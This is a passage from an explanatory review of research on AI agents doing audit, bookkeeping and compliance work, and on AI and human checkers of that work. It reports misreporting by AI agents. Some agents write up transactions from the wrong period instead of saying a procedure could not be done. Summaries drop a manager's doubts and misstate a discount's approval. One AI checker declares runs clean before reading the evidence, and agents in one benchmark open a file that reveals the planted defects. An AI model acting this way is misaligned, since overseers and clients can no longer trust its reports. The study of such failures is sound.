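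Busy people also take shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. An auditor with a long queue might similarly accept any match that has a document attached.

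Reviewers may be overloaded without anyone noticing, well before this causes a failure, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Warning signs could include a growing queue or a long run of approvals without questions. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes setting a limit on the rate of escalations in advance. If an agent exceeds it, the system narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver. Narrowing the agent's work is usually better for an audit team that is already stretched, because a second approver adds to the load. For example, the firm could assign complex contracts to staff from the start. It could also add reviewers or delay the audit opinion. If the firm tells the agent to escalate less without checking a random sample of what the agent then passes, the queue will shrink, but the firm won't know how many errors the agent missed.

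## Benchmarks of AI agents on audit work

Before an audit firm uses an agent on a client's audit, it can give the agent tasks with known answers and count the mistakes. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks that anyone can use to compare models. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on the kind of workpapers that firms give to junior auditors. In their main comparison, the best model passed every check in the auditors' marking scheme in 69% of its attempts.

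### Ninety tasks at six invented companies

Real audit files are confidential, so Huang and colleagues invented six companies in manufacturing and staffing. Their software generated each company's records from about 250 linked variables, so that a sale in the ledger would agree with its invoice and shipping record. Some variables came from statistics on real audits, with random noise added to protect the clients. Auditors spent more than 1,100 hours building and checking the material. The companies have an average of 179 files each, including their own records, letters from banks and customers, and the audit plan.

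In 45 of the tasks, an agent fills in a blank workpaper. In the other 45, it corrects a workpaper that an AI model has already filled in. The agent receives the risk assessment, and the workpaper lists the procedures to perform. An equivalent task in the pump maker's audit would tell the agent to compare invoices with contracts and test whether it did so properly, but not whether it would have thought of making that comparison.

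Auditors wrote or revised a rubric of about ten checks for each workpaper, such as whether a certain transaction is recorded correctly or whether the conclusion is right. A workpaper passes only if it meets all the checks that apply. Claude Opus 5.5 met 95.84% of the checks on average, but only 69.17% of its workpapers passed. The two figures are consistent because a model that gets each of ten checks right 96% of the time will get all ten right only about two-thirds of the time. The pass rate is more useful to a reviewer, who does not know in advance which check the agent got wrong.

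Claude Fable 5.1 passed 65.83% of the time, and the other nine models between 27.5% and 47.2%. The ranking depends partly on how long each model reasons. Most models ran at a medium reasoning setting, where GPT-6 Astra passed 43.61% of the time. At its maximum setting it passed 71.11%, more than any model in the main comparison, but each workpaper took 25 minutes instead of eight and cost $8.27 instead of $2.96. A firm that certifies a tool should therefore certify the reasoning setting along with the model.

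### One attempt and eight attempts

A language model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so each model attempted each of the 45 blank workpapers eight times. The single-attempt score is the share of a model's 360 attempts that passed. The all-eight score is the share of the 45 tasks that the model passed every time. Claude Opus 5.5's all-eight score was 44.44%, or 20 tasks.

The model passed 20 of the 45 tasks on all eight attempts, had mixed results on 19, and failed six every time. Those six tasks accounted for 48 of its 111 failures. If every attempt had the same independent 69% chance of success, the model would have passed only about two tasks (5%) on all eight attempts, and almost every task at least once.

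This helps a firm with limited time for review, as long as it can tell in advance which workpapers are likely to fail. The type of workpaper is a strong indicator. The table shows averages for all eleven models and the time auditors would need to do the same work by hand.

| Workpaper | Average pass rate | Median agent time | Estimated auditor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal-entry completeness | 95% | 7 minutes | 2–4 hours |
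| Accounts payable | 68% | 9 minutes | 4–6 hours |
| Cash | 56% | 8 minutes | 3–5 hours |
| Fixed assets | 54% | 8 minutes | 2–4 hours |
| Debt | 52% | 8 minutes | 3–5 hours |
| Journal-entry risk testing | 17% | 12 minutes | 6–10 hours |
| Revenue | 8% | 10 minutes | 8–12 hours |
| Accounts receivable | 4% | 12 minutes | 6–10 hours |

Agents were good at checking that a company had supplied all its ledger entries but poor at testing the entries that might point to fraud, and they almost never got a whole revenue or receivables workpaper right. These results are averages that include some weak models, but Claude Opus 5.5 also had the most trouble with revenue and receivables. It met 88% of the checks on revenue and 89% on receivables, compared with at least 96% on every other type of task.

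On this evidence, the pump maker's auditors should spend far more time reviewing an agent's work on revenue and receivables than reviewing its test of whether the ledger is complete. The missed discount and the insolvent customer in the earlier examples also fall in those areas. But the benchmark has at most six workpapers of each type, all from the same generator, so a firm should check whether the pattern holds for its own clients.

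A firm could also run the agent several times and send a person any workpaper on which the results differ. Each attempt with Claude Opus 5.5 costs $3.30 on average, which is cheap compared with an auditor's time. Repeated runs could expose many of the errors on the 19 tasks with mixed results. They would help less on the six tasks that the model always failed, because the results won't differ if the agent makes the same mistake every time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends more repeated runs where results vary or mistakes matter more, and advises testers to set the minimum acceptable results before they start.

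### Four recurring errors

Auditors compared some of the agents' workpapers with correct ones and found four recurring kinds of error. Huang and colleagues do not report how common each was.

Agents sometimes changed one part of a workpaper without considering the effect on the rest. For example, an agent might add figures to a table as extra detail and so accidentally include them in the column total.

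Agents also stopped searching too soon. To test whether a company has recorded sales in the right year, an auditor needs to know when the goods left. Some agents opened a short schedule of shipments around the year end, found it lacked the necessary detail, and concluded that the information was unavailable, although it was in the full shipping log. A reviewer who sees "not available" in a workpaper should ask which files the agent opened.

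The third error was accepting weak evidence. Agents matched customers' debts to a list of receipts that the client had prepared, when they should have used the bank statement. The agent in the earlier example made this mistake with the pump maker's insolvent customer.

Finally, agents tended not to leave a procedure unfinished. Auditors examine events after the year end because these can reveal problems with the year's figures. When the files contained no records from that later period, some agents instead tested and wrote up transactions from the year under audit. They should have recorded that they could not perform the procedure. This may be the hardest error for a busy reviewer to notice, because the workpaper contains real transactions and looks complete. It is also consistent with the evidence that agents seldom ask for missing information.

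### Agents correcting other agents' work

For the review tasks, Huang and colleagues took one workpaper for each of the 45 tasks, completed by a randomly chosen model. They gave the same set to ten models, with instructions to correct the errors and preserve what was right. Before review, 13 of the workpapers (28.89%) passed. After Claude Opus 5.5 corrected them, 28 passed (62.22%), the largest improvement of any model. GPT-6 Astra raised the number only to 15. Every model improved the average, but some individual workpapers got worse.

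Even the best result is slightly below the 69% that Claude Opus 5.5 scored when starting from a blank workpaper. The four models that did best on blank workpapers, including Opus 5.5, all did worse when they had a draft to correct, while the six weaker models did better. Strong models may be accepting errors in the draft that they would not have made themselves, a problem that experiments on AI checkers examine more directly. Chance could also explain some of the difference, because each model reviewed each workpaper only once.

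A second agent gives an audit firm a useful extra check, but it is a poor substitute for a human reviewer. After the best AI review, 17 of the 45 workpapers still had at least one error that the rubric could detect.

### How much time agents save

The agents typically took 7 to 12 minutes per workpaper, depending on the type, while the auditors' estimates ranged from 2 to 12 hours. These figures overstate the saving because they leave out the time a senior auditor spends on review, any corrections that follow, and the wait for replies from clients and banks. The auditors' times are also approximate, and the auditors differed in experience.

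Suppose a revenue workpaper takes ten hours by hand. If an agent produces it in ten minutes, but a person then needs four hours to review it and three to correct it, the firm saves just under three hours. The three types of workpaper with the lowest pass rates account for more than half of the estimated auditor time, so the largest potential savings are in the work that agents are least likely to get right.

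Agents' writing can slow review further. The researchers found that agents wrote too much about how they had reached an answer and were less clear about what the evidence showed and how it affected the conclusion. The agents also wrote in sentence fragments and formatted cells badly. The rubrics did not penalise any of this, so a workpaper could pass and still take a reviewer a long time to understand.

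In the main tests, agents worked by typing commands, but many business applications require a mouse and keyboard. When GPT-6 Astra used a mouse and keyboard to complete eight workpapers, its scores were similar, but the work took 283 minutes instead of 65. It also left document windows open, which made its activity hard for a person to follow.

Seven of the eight authors have worked for Modus Audit, an audit software company that supported the research. Such a company could benefit from the conclusion that agents save time but need professional oversight. Other researchers can check the scores because the team has published the tasks, rubrics and grading code.

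### Agents that prepare the accounts

A company's staff, or their agents, prepare the figures before an auditor sees them. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on this work with 160 tasks at ten simulated companies. The agents had to reconcile accounts, post entries, explain differences from the budget and calculate costs the company had not yet paid. Mercor, which sells expert-written data for training AI, built the benchmark with the finance software company Ramp.

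Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. No model passed more than 2.6% of the tasks on all eight attempts. On 93 of the 160 tasks, no model passed a single attempt. These scores are much lower than those on audit workpapers, but bookkeeping may not be harder for agents than auditing. The researchers deliberately chose sets of tasks on which three leading models had scored badly. They also gave agents a short request without a method or a list of files, whereas the audit workpapers set out each procedure.

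Benchek and colleagues classified 74 poor attempts by the three best models. Reasoning errors accounted for 59% to 79% of failures, depending on the model, and none came from misusing a tool. In one task, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. In another, a law firm had recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense when it should have recorded an asset. Muse Spark 1.1 found a $2,950 labelling mistake but missed the error with the fees because it never opened the document that determined how to treat them.

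Agents that prepare accounts and agents that audit them therefore make some of the same mistakes, such as accepting the wrong document as proof or overlooking the right one. If the pump maker and its auditor used the same model, the auditor's agent might accept a weak document for the same reason the client's agent did, though neither benchmark tests this.

Newer models score higher. In mid-November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%, each with a margin of error of nearly five points. The rise from 56.4% is an inexact measure of progress because the test has changed. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* describes a test that now has 100 tasks, averages four attempts instead of three, and penalises agents for hedging with several answers. Mercor reports that the best models still fully complete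 only a small share of tasks on the first attempt.

### Misleading accounts

*AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can recognise a company that is trying to deceive investors, which neither of the previous two benchmarks does. It is built from 84 SEC enforcement cases. In one task, models read 294 passages from company filings and judged whether each was misleading. All the passages were misleading, but GPT-5.5 recognised 4.1% of them, and the best of the eight models, Qwen3-32b-R, recognised 24.5%.

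The models looked for false statements, but many of the passages misled by leaving something out. The newspaper company Tribune, for example, reported that revenue had risen by 2% in 2002 because of improvements in its businesses. It did not mention that two of its newspapers had inflated their circulation figures. DeepSeek-V4-flash judged the passage to be a straightforward description.

An experienced auditor given only that passage might well have said the same, since nothing in it reveals the fraud. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how agents would perform with access to a company's records. But they do show that a firm should not treat an agent's approval of a well-written explanation as evidence that the explanation is true.

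High scores on this benchmark can also be misleading. In another task, models judged whether managers had correctly explained a change in profit. All 34 explanations were wrong, and the models could see the corrected figures. Five of the eight models were right every time, but a program that always answered "misleading" would have scored 100% on both tasks. Because the benchmark has no honest examples, it cannot measure how often a model would raise a false alarm.

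A model could give the right answer for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 correctly flagged a passage from a bank that had recorded fictitious loans, but only because the passage gave total assets smaller than the bank's loans. If the figures had been consistent, the model might not have flagged the passage.

### Errors outside the rubric

A passing workpaper in FinancialAuditBench has met about ten checks but may still contain errors that no check covers. For example, a workpaper would pass if the agent recorded the sixty invoices correctly but misread an unchecked discount clause. The share of error-free workpapers is therefore probably lower than the pass rate.

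The answer key can also be incomplete. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit test in which the data for one case broke two rules, but the original key listed only one defect. Under that key, an agent that found only the listed defect would seem to have found everything.

Pass rates also treat large and small errors alike. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, instead put a price on mistakes in simulated Brazilian tax filings. A missed defect cost the expected fine, and a false alarm cost 250 reais of an accountant's time. With clean documents, the best agent system's errors cost an average of 5,699 reais per company, compared with 108 for a strong set of fixed rules. In a later test on 60 companies, adding an agent to the rules found nine more real defects but also raised 123 false alarms. Using the model to transcribe scanned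 pages and the rules to check them worked better.

The researchers call these results exploratory, and fixed rules have an advantage when software has planted the defects. Still, the study gives firms a good reason to compare an agent with ordinary software as well as with people. It also shows how a benchmark can go wrong. In most attempts in the first experiment, the agents opened a file that revealed which kinds of defect the researchers had planted.

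### Messy clients and human reviewers

Real clients send the wrong file, send it late, or send two versions that conflict. The invented companies have some of these problems, but Huang and colleagues did not grade the parts of a workpaper affected by missing or faulty information. Their agents also could not ask the client or a bank for anything. Benchek and colleagues left out tasks that need a person's involvement, so their benchmark does not test whether an agent asks questions when it should. An agent could do well on both benchmarks and still struggle when a real client's information is wrong or missing.

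The benchmarks do not show how well human auditors do the same work. Huang and colleagues did not estimate human accuracy because too few auditors completed workpapers and their experience varied. A junior auditor might fail a strict test on a revenue workpaper too. Finding out whether agents do better or worse than auditors would require a blinded comparison.

The quality of the work after a person has reviewed it matters most to an audit firm. Suppose an agent gets 31% of workpapers wrong. If reviewers find and correct the errors in 90% of those, about 3% of all workpapers will still be wrong. If they do so in only 40%, about 19% will be. The agent's benchmark score is the same in both cases, so a firm also needs to measure how well its reviewers find the agent's errors.

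## Experiments on AI-written policy audits and AI checkers

Reviewers must check an agent's evidence as well as its conclusion, because an agent can reach the right conclusion and still cite irrelevant evidence. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) tested whether a language model that writes policy audits detects when its evidence belongs to a different case.

### Policy audits with evidence from the wrong case

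Yoo had a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, audit 60 passages from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and governance documents. The model wrote ten reports on each passage, one for each evidence condition, for a total of 600. Only the extra evidence varied between conditions, and the rubric stayed the same. Each report listed the issues and who had which obligations, quoted the passage, cited numbered pieces of evidence and stated the model's confidence.

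In one condition, the evidence was up to five sentences from the passage itself, which software selected for containing the most words such as "obligation", "risk" and "enforcement". In other conditions, it came from the internal activity of another model, Gemma 2 2B. Researchers can record this activity while a model reads a text and give the patterns readable labels, such as "transparency" or "accountability". Some researchers want auditors of AI systems to have this kind of access, known as white-box access, because a model's answers may not reveal enough about how it works. In a policy audit, though, internal evidence is at most a hint, because what a law requires depends on its wording, not on Gemma's internal activity. Yoo instructed the auditor to treat the passage as the main authority and to cite evidence only if it directly supported a finding.

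In the shuffled control, the auditor received internal evidence from a different passage, in the usual format and without warning. An auditor that checked for relevance would have cited very little of it. The equivalent test in the pump maker's audit would be to file another customer's contract behind an invoice and see whether the agent cites it.

Five reviewers shared the work of judging the reports. Before seeing any report, they wrote reference briefs from the passages. They then scored 240 reports against these briefs on a scale of 1 to 5, covering all 60 passages in four of the ten conditions. Grounding measures whether a report ties its main claims to the text of the passage.

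| Evidence given to the auditor | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Replacing the sentences with internal evidence hardly changed correctness but made the reports much less well grounded. Supplying both gave the most useful reports, although the gain over sentences alone was small, with 17 reports more useful, 3 less useful and 40 tied. The combined package averaged about 23 items, compared with 3 for the sentences alone, so the variety or amount of evidence could explain the difference.

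### Correct reports with irrelevant citations

Thirty-nine of the 60 shuffled reports scored 4 for correctness and 5 for misuse. The auditor could still read the passage, so it identified most of the issues correctly but cited evidence from another case. Only 3 of the 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak.

One passage, from Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, requires inspectors to keep what they learn confidential and lets people complain about violations. The shuffled report got the confidentiality duty partly right but cited evidence about transparency from another case. A reviewer who compared only the report's conclusion with the passage could easily have approved the report.

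Counting citations would not have exposed the problem. Reports with the right internal evidence contained 10.1 citations on average, and reports with shuffled evidence contained 9.7. The auditor cited 93% of one type of readable label when the labels belonged to the passage and 96% when they did not. A report with shuffled evidence can also pass a software check that each cited item exists in the evidence package.

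Even the correct labels deserved little trust. In a separate test, Yoo altered the questions put to Gemma, then restored parts of its original internal state to see which ones brought back the right answer. For questions about whether a rule was binding, restoring the state at the end of the prompt helped in two of the model's 26 layers, but the effect disappeared when Yoo reworded the prompt. For questions about who held authority, no part of the state passed the test. The auditor cited broad labels as support, but Yoo found only a narrow and fragile link between Gemma's internal state and its answers.

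A report that cites another case's evidence misuses it almost by definition, so it is more informative that most shuffled reports were still largely correct and that few contained a warning. The reports based on sentences alone had no internal evidence to misuse, which helps explain their perfect score.

The reviewers also disagreed about correctness. When two reviewers separately scored the same 20 passages, their correctness scores matched 48% of the time. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.25 for correctness but 0.88 for misuse of evidence. The difference between 4.60 and 4.70 for correctness therefore means little, but the finding that shuffled reports misused evidence is solid.

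Yoo tested only one auditor, Qwen 2.5 7B, which is far smaller and weaker than the models that audit firms can now use. A stronger model might notice that the evidence was irrelevant, so 39 in 60 is not an estimate of how often a current audit agent would fail in this way. The task was also easier than a full policy audit in one respect, because the auditor received the relevant passage instead of having to find it in a long document.

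Yoo did not test whether human auditors would be fooled. The reviewers had a reference brief and a specific question about misuse, while a manager with a queue of reports to approve would probably have neither.

### How closely models agree with legal experts

Most studies of AI compliance work compare a model's verdict with an expert's. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *AIReg-Bench*, had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, including systems for credit scoring and exam supervision. Each excerpt covered one of five articles of the EU AI Act, and the researchers steered about two-thirds of them towards subtle violations. Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, rated the probability that the system complied from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), with three people rating each excerpt.

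Ten models then did the same task. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts, with a weighted kappa of 0.863 against their median score. It matched the median on 60% of the excerpts and was within one point on all but seven. GPT-5 had a weighted kappa of 0.849. These are 2025 models, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

The experts often disagreed. One excerpt about credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Their overall agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which Marino and colleagues considered moderate and too low for strong conclusions. In a further test on 60 excerpts, Gemini 2.5 Pro qualified as an adequate substitute for each of the three experts compared with it. The model therefore gave scores like an expert's on questions where experts themselves differ, but this does not establish that the scores were legally correct.

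Some models were too lenient. The weakest, o3 mini, scored 54% of excerpts above the experts' median and 2% below it. A company using it to check its own documents would get false reassurance far more often than false alarms. Telling another lenient model, GPT-4o, to be harsh reduced its bias but made its scores less accurate overall.

A model can also agree with the experts without reading the law carefully. When Marino and colleagues withheld the text of the relevant article, GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.654, which still indicates substantial agreement. The model may have learned the Act in training or responded to how compliant the excerpt sounded. The experts and the models all wrote reasons for their scores, but the benchmark results compare only the scores, so a model that reached the right verdict for an irrelevant reason, as Yoo's auditor did, would score as well as one that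 reasoned correctly.

Later studies have found similar agreement on other tasks. The system in *PASTA* (2026) scores AI documentation against several policies at once, and its scores were within one point of the consensus of three compliance experts in about nine cases out of ten. It was better at judging which policy articles were relevant, where its correlation with the experts was 0.76, than at ranking documents by how seriously they violated a policy, where the correlation was 0.63. In *EADC* (2026), a model's scores for 36 answers about compliance had a correlation of 0.82 with human scores. In *Evaluating GenAI for automated EU AI Act compliance against human experts* (Cappelli, 2026), experts found a generative AI tool useful before an audit, though it had more difficulty with highly technical content and with questions that involved several regulations.

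In the most recent comparison, *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) tested complete products. They put 110 questions about the AI Act to five assistants built for regulatory work and three general-purpose systems, two of which used GPT-5.5. One question concerned a contractor that runs a region's gas supply, adapts a vendor's AI system and rebrands it. A good answer had to identify which articles determine whether the contractor becomes the system's provider. In a harder version of the test, a simulated user warned after each answer that it might contain invented material, and only the revised answer counted.

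Only two of the five specialist assistants consistently beat the general-purpose systems, so a company cannot assume that a product sold for compliance work is more reliable than an ordinary model with web search. Virgolin and colleagues scored references separately from answers, which is an improvement on comparing verdicts alone. But they counted a reference as correct if it named an expected article, even if the article did not support the claim, and they used another language model to judge whether the answers were right.

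Finck (2026), in *The Measurement Gap in the Automation of EU Law*, argues that no existing benchmark can evaluate doctrinal legal reasoning, the interpretation of rules that is central to legal work. Tools other than language models can also give unsupported verdicts. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, studied 12 tools, most of them questionnaires with fixed rules, and found that a report could give a plausible risk category without making clear which facts supported it.

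### Tracing a fault through six agents

When several agents share a task, a firm may use another AI system to find out which one introduced an error. In *Audit Without Verification*, Paul-Peter Arslan simulated a supply chain in which six agents certified raw materials, manufactured the goods, inspected them, shipped them, and received them at a distribution centre and then at a shop. Software placed a fault at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier records or a missing document. Arslan also included a version of each case without the fault to measure false alarms.

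Each agent saw only the information available to its own company, then reported whether it had found a problem, what kind, which step it suspected and what it had observed. Arslan ran the experiment twice, once with GPT-4.1 mini as all six agents and once with Claude Haiku 4.5, using 345,600 requests each time.

Arslan originally set out to study shared responsibility. Some agents read that they were personally responsible for reporting problems, and others read that all the companies shared the responsibility. One, three or six companies controlled the six steps. Arslan preregistered the prediction that shared responsibility would weaken reporting more as the number of companies grew. The results did not support this for either model.

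The null result applies only to whether the effect grows. Agents with individual responsibility were somewhat better at telling faulty cases from clean ones, by 3.8 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini and 5.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5, regardless of the number of companies. However, Arslan had not planned that comparison, and for GPT-4.1 mini the advantage was clear only with the most emphatic of three wordings. These findings are therefore weak evidence that telling audit agents to take personal responsibility will make them more careful.

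The main finding came from a test in which a separate AI auditor, Qwen3-30B, had to name the step where each fault began. In one condition it read the six agents' reports and the documents from the start of the process, and in another it read the raw documentation of the same cases.

When GPT-4.1 mini was used for all six agents, no agent named the true source in 59.5% of the cases Arslan analysed. In those cases, the auditor found the source 4.1% of the time from the reports and 60.3% of the time from the raw documents. Random guessing among the five possible steps would have been right 20% of the time.

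The auditor did so much worse than chance because, in 95% of all cases, it chose a step that an agent had proposed. When every proposal was wrong, the auditor was almost certain to be wrong too. GPT-4.1 mini made this worse by blaming the first step for nearly every missing document, regardless of where the document was lost.

The auditor was also poor at rejecting false alarms. When an agent reported a fault that did not exist, the auditor blamed an innocent company in 34% of cases with GPT-4.1 mini as the agents and 63% with Claude Haiku 4.5. When there was no fault and no agent reported one, the auditor correctly made no accusation in any of 7,996 cases. Together, these results suggest that the auditor was mostly repeating what the agents had reported.

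The auditor's instructions also affected its findings. When an earlier version stated that someone had introduced a fault, the auditor agreed that there was one in 62% and 83% of clean cases in which every agent had been silent. An audit firm that asks an AI checker to "find the error in this workpaper" may likewise receive a report of an error even if the workpaper contains none.

### The gain and cost of deleting one clause

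Reports and raw documents differ in many ways, so that comparison could not show why the auditor failed. Arslan therefore deleted the clause in each report that began "Suspected origin" and named a step, and left everything else, including the agents' observations, unchanged. The table gives the share of faults that the auditor traced to the right step.

| Model used for the six agents | Did any agent name the true source? | Reports with the clause | Reports without it | Raw documents |
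|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

For GPT-4.1 mini, deleting the clause improved performance by 41.2 percentage points when no agent had named the true source and reduced it by 14.7 points when one had. (Both figures come from unrounded data.) The agents' suggestions were useful when they were right, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 the auditor did better with correct suggestions than with the raw documents.

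Whether to delete the clause depends on how often the suggestions are wrong. Let w be the share of cases in which no agent names the true source. The average change in accuracy, in percentage points, is:

41.2 × w − 14.7 × (1 − w)

Deleting the clause would raise accuracy if the suggestions were wrong in more than about 26% of cases (55.9 × w > 14.7, where w is the share of cases in which they are wrong). Accuracy would fall by about 9 points if they were wrong in 10% of cases and rise by about 13 points if they were wrong in half.

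The same calculation for Claude Haiku 4.5 gives a break-even of 25%. Its agents failed to name the true source in 27% of the cases analysed, which is very close to that figure. Deleting the clause left the auditor's overall accuracy almost unchanged. GPT-4.1 mini's failure rate of 59.5% was far above the break-even.

A firm should not treat 26% as a general rule. The harm from deletion is especially uncertain, and at the extremes of Arslan's 95% confidence intervals, the break-even would range from 9% to 42%. The calculation also weights all mistakes equally. If wrongly blaming a vendor is worse than failing to find the source, the firm would need to count the two separately.

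Arslan repeated the test on smaller samples with two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5. When GPT-4.1 mini's suggestions were wrong, GPT-5 found the true source 5.0% of the time with the clause and 28.1% without it. Claude Sonnet 5 found it 13.5% of the time with the clause and 52.5% without it. Using a stronger model was therefore not enough to solve the problem. When the suggestions were right, though, deleting the clause reduced accuracy more for these auditors, by 17.5 to 30 points, which puts their break-even between 31% and 57%.

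In a second simulation, six agents from different vendors built, tested and released software. When the suggestions were wrong, deleting the clause gained 48 points with one model and 61 with the other, and it caused no clear loss when they were right. The remaining reports apparently contained enough information for the auditor to find the source on its own. A firm would have little reason to keep the clause in that setting.

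The deletion test was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance. But Arslan fixed the methods for the stronger auditors and the software simulation before collecting those data, and the gain appeared every time. The clause was only part of the problem, because the auditor still did better with raw documents when the agents' suggestions were wrong.

An audit firm could estimate its own break-even point by planting known errors in past files, running its agents on them, and then running its AI checker both with and without the agents' conclusions. It would need to repeat the test after changing either model.

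### Giving the checker independent evidence

Yoo's auditor could read the passage, so it often reached the right conclusion but cited irrelevant evidence. Arslan's auditor had mostly other agents' reports to go on, so it repeated their mistakes. In both cases, a useful check needed evidence that did not depend on the conclusion under review. Yoo's reviewers could judge the reports because they had first written their briefs from the passage, and Arslan's auditor improved when it could work from the documents.

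For the pump maker's invoices, the firm could give a second agent the contracts and delivery notes but withhold the first agent's finding that the prices agree. A person could then review the invoices on which the two agents disagree. Arslan suggests keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields so that a firm can hide the conclusions from the checker. Revealing them after the checker has answered might preserve some of the benefit of correct suggestions, but Arslan did not test this. The same cause may explain why the strongest models had trouble correcting drafts in FinancialAuditBench.

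Agents' reports can also omit doubts that a checker needs to know about. In one *EAIR* simulation, a manager was personally inclined to support an 18% discount that the pricing committee had not approved. The first summary dropped the manager's reservation in 137 of 146 cases. Later, when two records disagreed about the discount's status, the agent combining them chose the more definite version in 41 of 50 cases and never pointed out the contradiction. In a quarter of all runs, the final email to the customer misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. A checker that read only the later summaries would have had no reason to question the email.

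The same researchers gave an AI auditor the full record of 100 runs, including messages, actions and source documents. It flagged all 44 runs that contained the failure they were looking for and reported problems in 33 of the other 56. Those problems may have been real, since an agent can avoid one failure and commit another. In a later set of runs, the researchers judged 28 of the auditor's 30 additional findings to be real problems, although they were assessing their own system. A firm would still need people to sort through the extra findings.

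Requiring a strict report format made the findings much easier to check. When the model had to give a step number and an exact quotation for each piece of evidence, software could trace the citations in 80 of 81 findings back to the record, compared with 42 of 87 when the same model wrote free text. This saves a reviewer time, but the reviewer must still read the cited step, because a citation can be genuine but irrelevant, as Yoo's were.

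Giving a checker access to the evidence doesn't help if the checker doesn't read it. With the same records and instructions, Grok 4.20 flagged only 18 of the 44 failures. According to its logs, it issued commands to inspect the files, then declared the runs clean before the results came back. A firm should therefore log what its AI checker opens and reject any clean verdict given before the checker has seen the evidence.

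Using a different company's model as the checker does not guarantee independence either. In the study by Marino and colleagues, GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini agreed with each other more closely (0.92) than either did with the legal experts (0.78 and 0.73), even though they came from different companies. Both were too lenient on 42.5% of the excerpts. If one of them wrote a compliance report and the other checked it, their agreement would be weak evidence that the report was right.

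A checker that gathers independent evidence by rereading every contract repeats much of the original work. Even with the raw documents, Arslan's auditor missed between 23% and 40% of sources, too many for it to replace a human reviewer. The documents can also be wrong. Two agents that separately read the pump maker's payment spreadsheet could both conclude that the insolvent customer had paid.

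## Experiments on people reviewing AI work

A person who reviews an agent's work can make two kinds of mistake, and either can leave the accounts wrong. Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, often because of automation bias. In the pump maker's audit, a reviewer would make this mistake by passing the insolvent customer's debt as paid. Under-reliance means rejecting or discounting output that is right, such as the agent's correct warning about a discount clause.

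People also miss errors in work by other people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a literature review, describes trials in which journ
peer reviewers read papers that contained known errors. In one trial, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. A reviewer who misses half of an agent's errors may therefore be no worse at checking AI work than at checking human work. Researchers can test whether AI makes a difference by keeping the work the same and changing only whether reviewers are told that a person or an AI did it.

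### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers told teachers at random that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI system. The grade was always either too harsh, for work that deserved 8, or too lenient, for work that deserved 2. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could find the fair grade by counting the correct answers.

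The teachers then gave their own grades. The table shows how far these grades were from the fair grade on average. The last column adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as their subject, county and experience.

| Suggested grade | Distance with human label | Distance with AI label | Adjusted effect of AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
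| 3 points too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When a suggested grade was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair grade if they thought the suggestion came from an AI rather than a human. The adjusted difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance under the human label. The unadjusted difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient grades, the label made no clear difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. However, a combined analysis did find that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

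The suggested grade influenced teachers more than the label did. A teacher who left the grade at 5 would have been 3 points away from the fair grade. Although the exercise came with the answers marked, teachers on average corrected only about half of the error when the suggestion was too harsh and less than half when it was too lenient, whoever had supposedly made it.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took strictness as a sign of competence, so they trusted a harsh AI more than a lenient one. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after they had chosen their own grade, and on average they rated human graders as more able than AI, whether the grading was harsh or lenient.

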